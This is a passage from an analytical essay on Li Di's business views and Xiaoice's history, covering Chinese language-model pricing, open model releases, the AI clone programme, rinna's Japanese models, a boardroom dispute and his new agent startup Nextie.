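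The gaps are larger on harder work. 字母榜 reported that GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work, and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3. Both versions use the same base model with 743 billion parameters, so the whole improvement came from further training. Morgan Stanley also found that makers tended to charge more for the output of models that scored higher on an index of ability. Makers would struggle to charge more for better models if buyers could not tell which ones were better, so this pricing pattern is the best evidence against Li's "bad money" claim, at least for 2026. Public tests were less informative about the products of 2023, and he may have described that market more accurately.

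Li still holds that no great technical barrier protects models built on the Transformer, the standard design. He told Zhao that any lead is only a matter of time. Morgan Stanley's analysts disagree. They think a leading company can easily release a small, cheap version of its best model, while a middling company will find it much harder to build a leading one. The latest models from Moonshot and Alibaba have 2.8 trillion and 2.4 trillion parameters, so keeping up costs far more than it did in 2023. Li could be right that rivals eventually catch up with any model and still be wrong about the business, if customers pay well for the newest model in the months before rivals match it.

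### Open release

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was the first big test of Li's warning about open models. 杨 recounts in *DeepSeek一周年,中美AI之路再对比* that American newspapers compared its performance with that of the leading American models. According to Lee, Chinese executives came back from the New Year holiday demanding it for their own companies. 01.AI, which had already stopped training very large models, built its new business platform on DeepSeek's models. A free model displaced others because it was better, the opposite of what Li had feared.

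Open release also helped developers learn from one another. In an interview with the Financial Times (2026), Lee compared Chinese AI to a study group and argued that sharing models had let companies with few resources progress rapidly. DeepSeek, for example, described its methods for R1 in a public paper that any competitor could follow. Rivals therefore didn't have to repeat every failed experiment, which reduced some of the duplication Li complained about.

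By August 2026 open Chinese models were competing with leading closed ones on some tasks. Zhipu said GLM-5.3 came first in the world on CyberGym, a test of security skills, with 84.5%. It also reported that the model completed more of a set of hard programming tasks than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 while using less than half as many tokens. These are the developer's own figures, and it chose which comparisons to publish. That month Alibaba openly released Qwen3.8-Flash, which had cost a ninth as much to train as its predecessor, according to DoNews. Li expected open release to leave the industry with inferior products, and that has clearly not happened. (Xiaoice's own Japanese arm had released open models too.)

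The commercial half of his warning has held up better. Giving a model away makes it harder to recover the cost of training, and in August 2026 several Chinese developers were changing their terms. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, reported new commercial licences along with the higher prices. Morgan Stanley described a shift from free use to licences under which large users must negotiate payment. However, its analysts did not think open models would ruin the business, because they expected cheaper models to raise total use enough to increase demand for computing. In one survey, 63% of companies were using both open and closed models.

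Running an open model is expensive. GLM-5.3's 743 billion parameters take up 743 gigabytes even at one byte each, so a company needs ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory just to hold them. Many customers will prefer to pay someone else to run the model. The original developer can therefore earn money from a free model, though it has to compete with every other company that runs it.

### Waste or search

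Like Li Di, Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, objected to the number of similar models. In November 2023 he told an industry event in Shenzhen that "constantly redeveloping foundational large models represents an enormous waste of social resources". Confino (2023) noted in *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’* that Baidu had released its own Ernie 4.0 only a month earlier.

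Robin Li compared large models to operating systems. He said a few would be enough and everyone else should build millions of applications on them. This would have suited Baidu, which wanted to be one of the few. Li Di instead concluded from the same duplication that the model itself would earn little, and he did not want Xiaoice to compete on the price of access to one. Zhou Ming, the founder of a Chinese language-model company, told China Daily in April 2023 that start-ups should not "chase large models and burn money". He thought they could train a model for tens of millions of yuan and then tailor it to each customer.

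The price war ended some of the duplication that Robin Li complained about. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan said in June 2024 that many companies had trained models out of fear of falling behind, when they were actually users of the technology. Once access became very cheap, they could go back to being users, which he expected to reduce waste. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, hoped that models would become like water and electricity. Both men were selling models and had reason to sound positive about the price cuts, which Cheng reported from a conference in Beijing. But Wang's point is sound, and it weakens Li Di's view of cheap models as a sign of decay, because low prices discourage companies from building redundant models.

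As Huang Minlie argued, China needed some models of its own, and Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) reports that American restrictions on technology for the country have tightened since. This is a strong argument for having several Chinese developers, though it hardly justifies 200 models.

The argument for many attempts is that nobody knew in advance who would succeed. If each company independently has a 2% chance of building an outstanding model, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With a hundred companies, it is about 87%. The chance is lower if the companies copy the same design, because they will then tend to fail together. Song-Chun Zhu's advice that China explore several routes at once, which CSET summarised, therefore supports trying many different approaches, but not having many companies imitate one another.

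DeepSeek was about four months old when Robin Li made his speech, and few people would have picked it as the company to keep. If investors and officials had limited the field to the established firms that autumn, they might well have stopped DeepSeek, whose model 01.AI and many others later adopted.

The search looks inexpensive in hindsight. A hundred training runs at Zhang Xin's figure of $12 million each would cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the 37.6 billion yuan that Moonshot alone had raised by May 2026. That total excludes salaries, failed runs and, most importantly, chips, which were so scarce in China that a weak team's purchase could delay a strong team. Li Di and Robin Li's complaint was fair for most of the individual models, but it does not show that China would have done better with far fewer attempts.

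## Xiaoice's own choices and where Li saw value

Li wanted Xiaoice to sell finished products with the model built in, and told TMTPost that companies should do "something meaningful rather than just churning out models". A software company that buys API access pays by the token and can often switch easily to a cheaper supplier. A carmaker that buys a complete voice assistant also gets a personality, a voice, links to the car's controls and technical support, so it can't compare suppliers on price alone.

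Li claimed that Xiaoice supplied more than 60% of the conversational systems in the smart cabins of China's ten leading car brands, and 90% of the country's automatically generated financial text. Both are company figures, and he did not explain how Xiaoice had calculated them. The second could mean very little, because a program that summarises every stock-exchange filing produces a lot of text whether or not anyone pays much for it.

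Li's other main example was digital employees. In his December 2022 speech, he argued that a decade of corporate software had reached many people but turned few of them into customers, and that AI Beings were much better at converting them. According to Zou, he cited as evidence a 39% retention rate for Xiaoice Island, the company's social app. Zou doesn't give the period, which matters because 39% would be fairly ordinary after a day but remarkable after a month.

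Li told TMTPost that an AI partner with a long-term emotional bond to its user was worth more in the long run than a useful AI product. He did not explain why, but the reason is probably commercial. People can quickly replace a translation tool, whereas leaving a companion that remembers years of conversation means starting again.

### The AI clone programme

Xiaoice tried this idea on consumers with its AI clones. On 16 May 2023 it offered places to 300 people, according to Pandaily's *Xiaoice Launches “GPT Clone Program”*. Applicants in China and Japan supplied at least three minutes of video and links to their social media accounts. Xiaoice used neural networks to copy the voice and face, and a language model to produce the conversation. Three minutes of speech is about 450 words, which may be enough to imitate a voice but reveals little about a personality. Much of the character presumably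 came from the person's posts, or from patterns the language model had learned about how similar people talk.

Dong reported that the company planned to have 100,000 clones by the end of the year if the first 300 proved controllable. It started much more slowly. Liao (2023), in *China’s AI Stocks Surge After Xiaoice Launches First Clones*, mentioned a plan to release one new clone every Thursday. At that rate, the first 300 alone would have taken almost six years.

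Users talked to the clones in an app called X Eva. According to Jing Daily Culture, they could pay 6 yuan a month for voice messages and access to the clone's social feed, or 30 yuan a month to also get video calls and help with office work. Most of the revenue went to the person who had been cloned.

Whether such a subscription makes money depends on the cost of compute. Suppose a heavy user consumes 100,000 tokens a day, or 3 million a month, including earlier messages that the model has to process again. At OpenAI's March 2023 price, those tokens would cost about 43 yuan, more than the pricier subscription. At ByteDance's May 2024 price, they would cost 2.40 yuan. Xiaoice ran its own model, so its costs were different, and voice and video would add to them. Still, the fall in token prices, which Li did not expect, helped the kind of product he wanted to sell.

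One early clone copied Hu Wenjie, a controversial internet celebrity, and users started 300,000 conversations with it. Critics complained that clones could let celebrities with damaged reputations return in a new form. Xiaoice replied that it believed in second chances for clones that obeyed the law.

On 5 June 2023, shares in Beijing Quanshi World Online rose 10% and shares in Guangzhou Frontop Digital Creative rose 20%, the daily limit for each. Xiaoice was not listed, so investors bought shares in companies with related businesses. Jing Daily Culture also named two companies that worked with Xiaoice among the beneficiaries. The gains show how eager investors were for anything connected with AI that summer, but they are poor evidence that clones would earn money.

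The sign-up form did not fully settle the question of consent, because a person can agree to be cloned without agreeing to every sentence the clone will later produce. Dong noted that nobody had settled who would be responsible if a clone said something illegal. Chinese social media users also worried about privacy and fraud, according to Global Times' *Online avatar actualized, providing emotional connection but with potential uncanny risks* (2023). Xiaoice responded by offering no API and keeping the clones inside its own app. This made misuse harder and also suited Xiaoice because it wanted to sell finished products.

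Wang Chao, the founder of a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that clones might be popular for a while but would struggle to last, because people want real company. In January 2024, however, Xiaoice said that the clones had attracted 800,000 creators after six months of testing, and that the top ones earned more than 100,000 yuan a month and about a million a year.

The 800,000 creators would be eight times the target if each had made a working clone, but the company may have counted everyone who registered. The million-yuan annual figure must be partly a projection, since the first clones had been available for only about seven months. Earning that much from the 6-yuan monthly subscription would take nearly 14,000 subscribers for a full year, before the platform took its share. A celebrity with millions of followers could reach that, but Xiaoice gave no average or total, so we know little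 about what other creators earned.

By then users could also talk to the clones on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, so Xiaoice had loosened its rule about keeping them in one app. No later figures for users or revenue have turned up, and it is unclear how long the clone service lasted. Xiaoice does not seem to have had a huge consumer success, since Zhao describes it as struggling in this period to keep its existing lead in digital employees and virtual people.

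### A registered model and rinna's open ones

A week after Xiaoice announced the official registration of its own "Xiaoice Large Model", Li told TMTPost that the company would not create China's ChatGPT. Xiaoice wanted a model to run its clones and digital employees, not a general assistant to sell to the public. Li said the company had been developing large-model technology since 2021. In May 2023 he said it had finished its GPT model six months earlier, which would be around the time ChatGPT came out.

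His position on open release is harder to defend. He said that neither the clones nor the Xiaoice model would be open. But Xiaoice's Japanese arm, rinna, had released four open language models on 21 December 2023, three weeks before the interview appeared. Its own list shows a long series of them:

| Released | Models | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Japanese GPT-NeoX | 3.6 billion | rinna's own training |
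| July–August 2023 | Bilingual GPT-NeoX | 4 billion | rinna's own training |
| October 2023 | Youri | 7 billion | Meta's Llama 2 |
| December 2023 | Nekomata | 7 and 14 billion | Alibaba's Qwen |
| May–July 2024 | Youko | 8 and 70 billion | Meta's Llama 3 |
| October 2024 | Baku | 2 billion | Google's Gemma 2 |
| February–March 2025 | Bakeneko | 32 billion | Mostly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |

From October 2023, rinna therefore adapted other companies' open models. To make the larger Nekomata, it took Alibaba's finished model and continued the next-token training on 66 billion tokens of Japanese and English text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so this step needed about 1% of the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla (14 billion parameters × 66 billion tokens, against 70 billion × 1.4 trillion).

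The choice of starting model also affected running costs. In its announcement of Nekomata, rinna explained that Llama 2 had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, chosen mainly for English, while Qwen had 152,000. Llama 2 needed 0.40 tokens per byte of Japanese text and Qwen needed 0.24. The same Japanese text therefore took 40% fewer tokens with Qwen, which made it faster and cheaper to process.

All of this depended on Meta and Alibaba opening their models. The company also used its open models to advertise a paid service, Tamashiru Custom, which adapts language models for businesses. That is close to Li's idea of earning money from the finished product. He might reply that he opposed only careless open release, but he never explained what a careful release would look like.

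Li told Zhao that at the end of 2023 the Japanese models took six of the top ten places on "Japan's Hugging Face", including first, and beat Meta's Llama. Hugging Face is a site where developers publish models. By then rinna had released 15 language models in 2023, enough to fill six places.

It is unclear which ranking he meant. LLM-jp's *Announcement of Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard* (2024) introduced a ranking made with Hugging Face, but only in November 2024. Li may have been thinking of downloads, since in 2023 he had called his team's model the most downloaded open GPT model in Japan. He may also have meant a Japanese benchmark run by Stability AI. *lm-evaluation-harness*, a page of undated personal notes on Scrapbox, puts one of rinna's 3.6-billion-parameter models first on an early version of that benchmark.

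rinna made a more modest claim in its December 2023 announcement. It reported that the best Nekomata model scored 69.86 on that benchmark, level with "some" 70-billion-parameter models. This is impressive for a model a fifth of the size, but rinna would surely have mentioned first place if the model had achieved it. Beating Llama in Japanese is also less surprising given that some of the winning models may have been Llama 2 with extra Japanese training.

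### The dispute over building models in China

In September 2026, Li gave Zhao a different account of Xiaoice's choices. Zhao describes the chairman, Harry Shum, as the company's real controller and writes that in 2023 he barred the team from continuing to train large models in China. Li says Shum refused to let him buy compute, so he turned to the Japanese team, using compute borrowed from Microsoft. He says he had thought of himself as the founder in charge and discovered too late that the larger shareholder could overrule him.

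Li's account is one side of a dispute, and no public reply from Shum or Xiaoice has turned up. The dates of rinna's releases partly fit his account, because the Japanese team published larger models as 2023 went on. But rinna had been publishing language models since April 2021, so the Japanese work did not begin as a way around the ban. The registration of a Chinese model in January 2024 doesn't contradict Li, because Xiaoice could have registered a model it had already trained or adapted one from elsewhere.

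Shum may have had ordinary financial reasons for refusing. Zhao writes that Xiaoice still had 100 million yuan in cash, about $14 million. At Zhang Xin's estimate of $12 million for training GPT-3, a single run would have used most of it, and a failed run could have put the company out of business. At the Guosheng estimate of $1.4 million, Xiaoice could have afforded several attempts. Adapting an open model, as rinna did, would have cost even less. The financial case for refusing depends on what Li wanted to build, but he does not give a size or budget in his account of the refusal.

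Li then lost a struggle for control of the company and had to leave. The summary attached to Zhao's article dates this to 2023, but the text dates it to 2024. The text must be right, because TMTPost interviewed Li as chief executive in January 2024, and Zhao writes that Li spent eleven years on a project that began in December 2013.

This history makes Li's public scepticism look more convenient. A chief executive can hardly tell a reporter that his chairman won't pay for chips, and it sounds much better to say that the company is staying out of a pointless race. Some of what he told TMTPost, especially his promise not to compete over compute, probably also served to explain a limit that Shum had set.

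I would be wrong, though, to treat all of it as a cover story.

Li was already saying in February 2023 that most companies did not need a model like OpenAI's, and he has kept to small models since leaving Xiaoice, when he was free to do otherwise. He could also think large models were overhyped and still want to train one, because a company that sells finished products may want control over the model inside them. Li most likely believed most of what he said in January 2024 but left out that he had wanted to do more.

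The later account has its own bias. Zhao's interview appeared on 17 September 2026, the day Li's new company opened its first product to testers, and people are more willing to back a founder who was prevented from joining the boom than one who misjudged it.

### Nextie

Li introduced that company, Nextie, at a start-up event in December 2025. He had the support of Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive who now runs the start-up programme 奇绩创坛 (MiraclePlus), and by the time of the interview a team of seven was working in the programme's shared offices. The product, 小团子 ("little dumpling"), is a group of AI agents with distinct characters. They can show anger, refuse requests, compete with each other and vote a member out of the group, and this behaviour is supposedly for the user's benefit.

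Arguments between agents use a lot of compute. Suppose five agents discuss a question for three rounds, each writing 500 tokens a round and reading everything from the rounds before. They write 7,500 tokens and read 37,500, or 45,000 in total, compared with 500 for one agent's single answer. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, but the discussion still uses many times more compute than the single answer. This helps explain why Li wants small cognitive models that can run on the user's own device.

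It also explains his preferred measure, the cost of chips divided by revenue. Imagine an app with a million users that takes in 10 million yuan a month and spends 9 million on compute, and another with 50,000 users that takes in 3 million and spends 600,000. The larger app has a ratio of 0.9 and keeps 1 million yuan, while the smaller one has a ratio of 0.2 and keeps 2.4 million. One weakness of the measure is that a company can improve its ratio by driving away its heaviest users and shrinking. It also leaves out salaries, which matter less for a team of seven than for most companies.

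Li thinks that the usual ways of charging for software date from the era of email and do not suit large models. He told Zhao that if a model contributes to a decision or a creative work, the price should depend on what it contributed. This would let Nextie charge more for a long argument among agents than for a quick answer. But customers would have to agree on what good advice was worth, often before they knew whether it had worked.

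His view of companionship has changed somewhat. He now calls AI social networking a false proposition and says that building a virtual boyfriend just for chatting undervalues emotional intelligence, which he thinks should be part of everything an AI does. According to Jing Daily Culture, virtual girlfriends and boyfriends were the main selling point of X Eva, his company's app. He still thinks that closeness to people matters more than ability. His example is the husky, which is weaker and sillier than a wolf but lives comfortably because people like having it around.

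In an interview on 7 December 2026, he applied this to AI agents, which had been moving from conversation to work that year. 孟 and 吴 (2026) report in *明日新程（Nextie）创始人、“小冰之父”李笛* his view that newer and cheaper tools will always replace tools that offer only efficiency, and that customers pay extra for attachment and for things they can't replace. He said Nextie had refused to build a pure task toolbox, even though that was the easiest way to get revenue quickly. Instead, it was putting its resources into a thinking partner that keeps emotional memories and challenges the user's opinions.

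Li is probably right that a tool with no other advantage has to keep getting better or cheaper. But customers may keep paying well for whichever tool is currently best, as they do for the newest models. Xiaoice's history also casts doubt on the idea that attachment protects a business. The company had spent almost a decade building emotional bonds before the large-model boom, and by Zhao's account it still fell behind.
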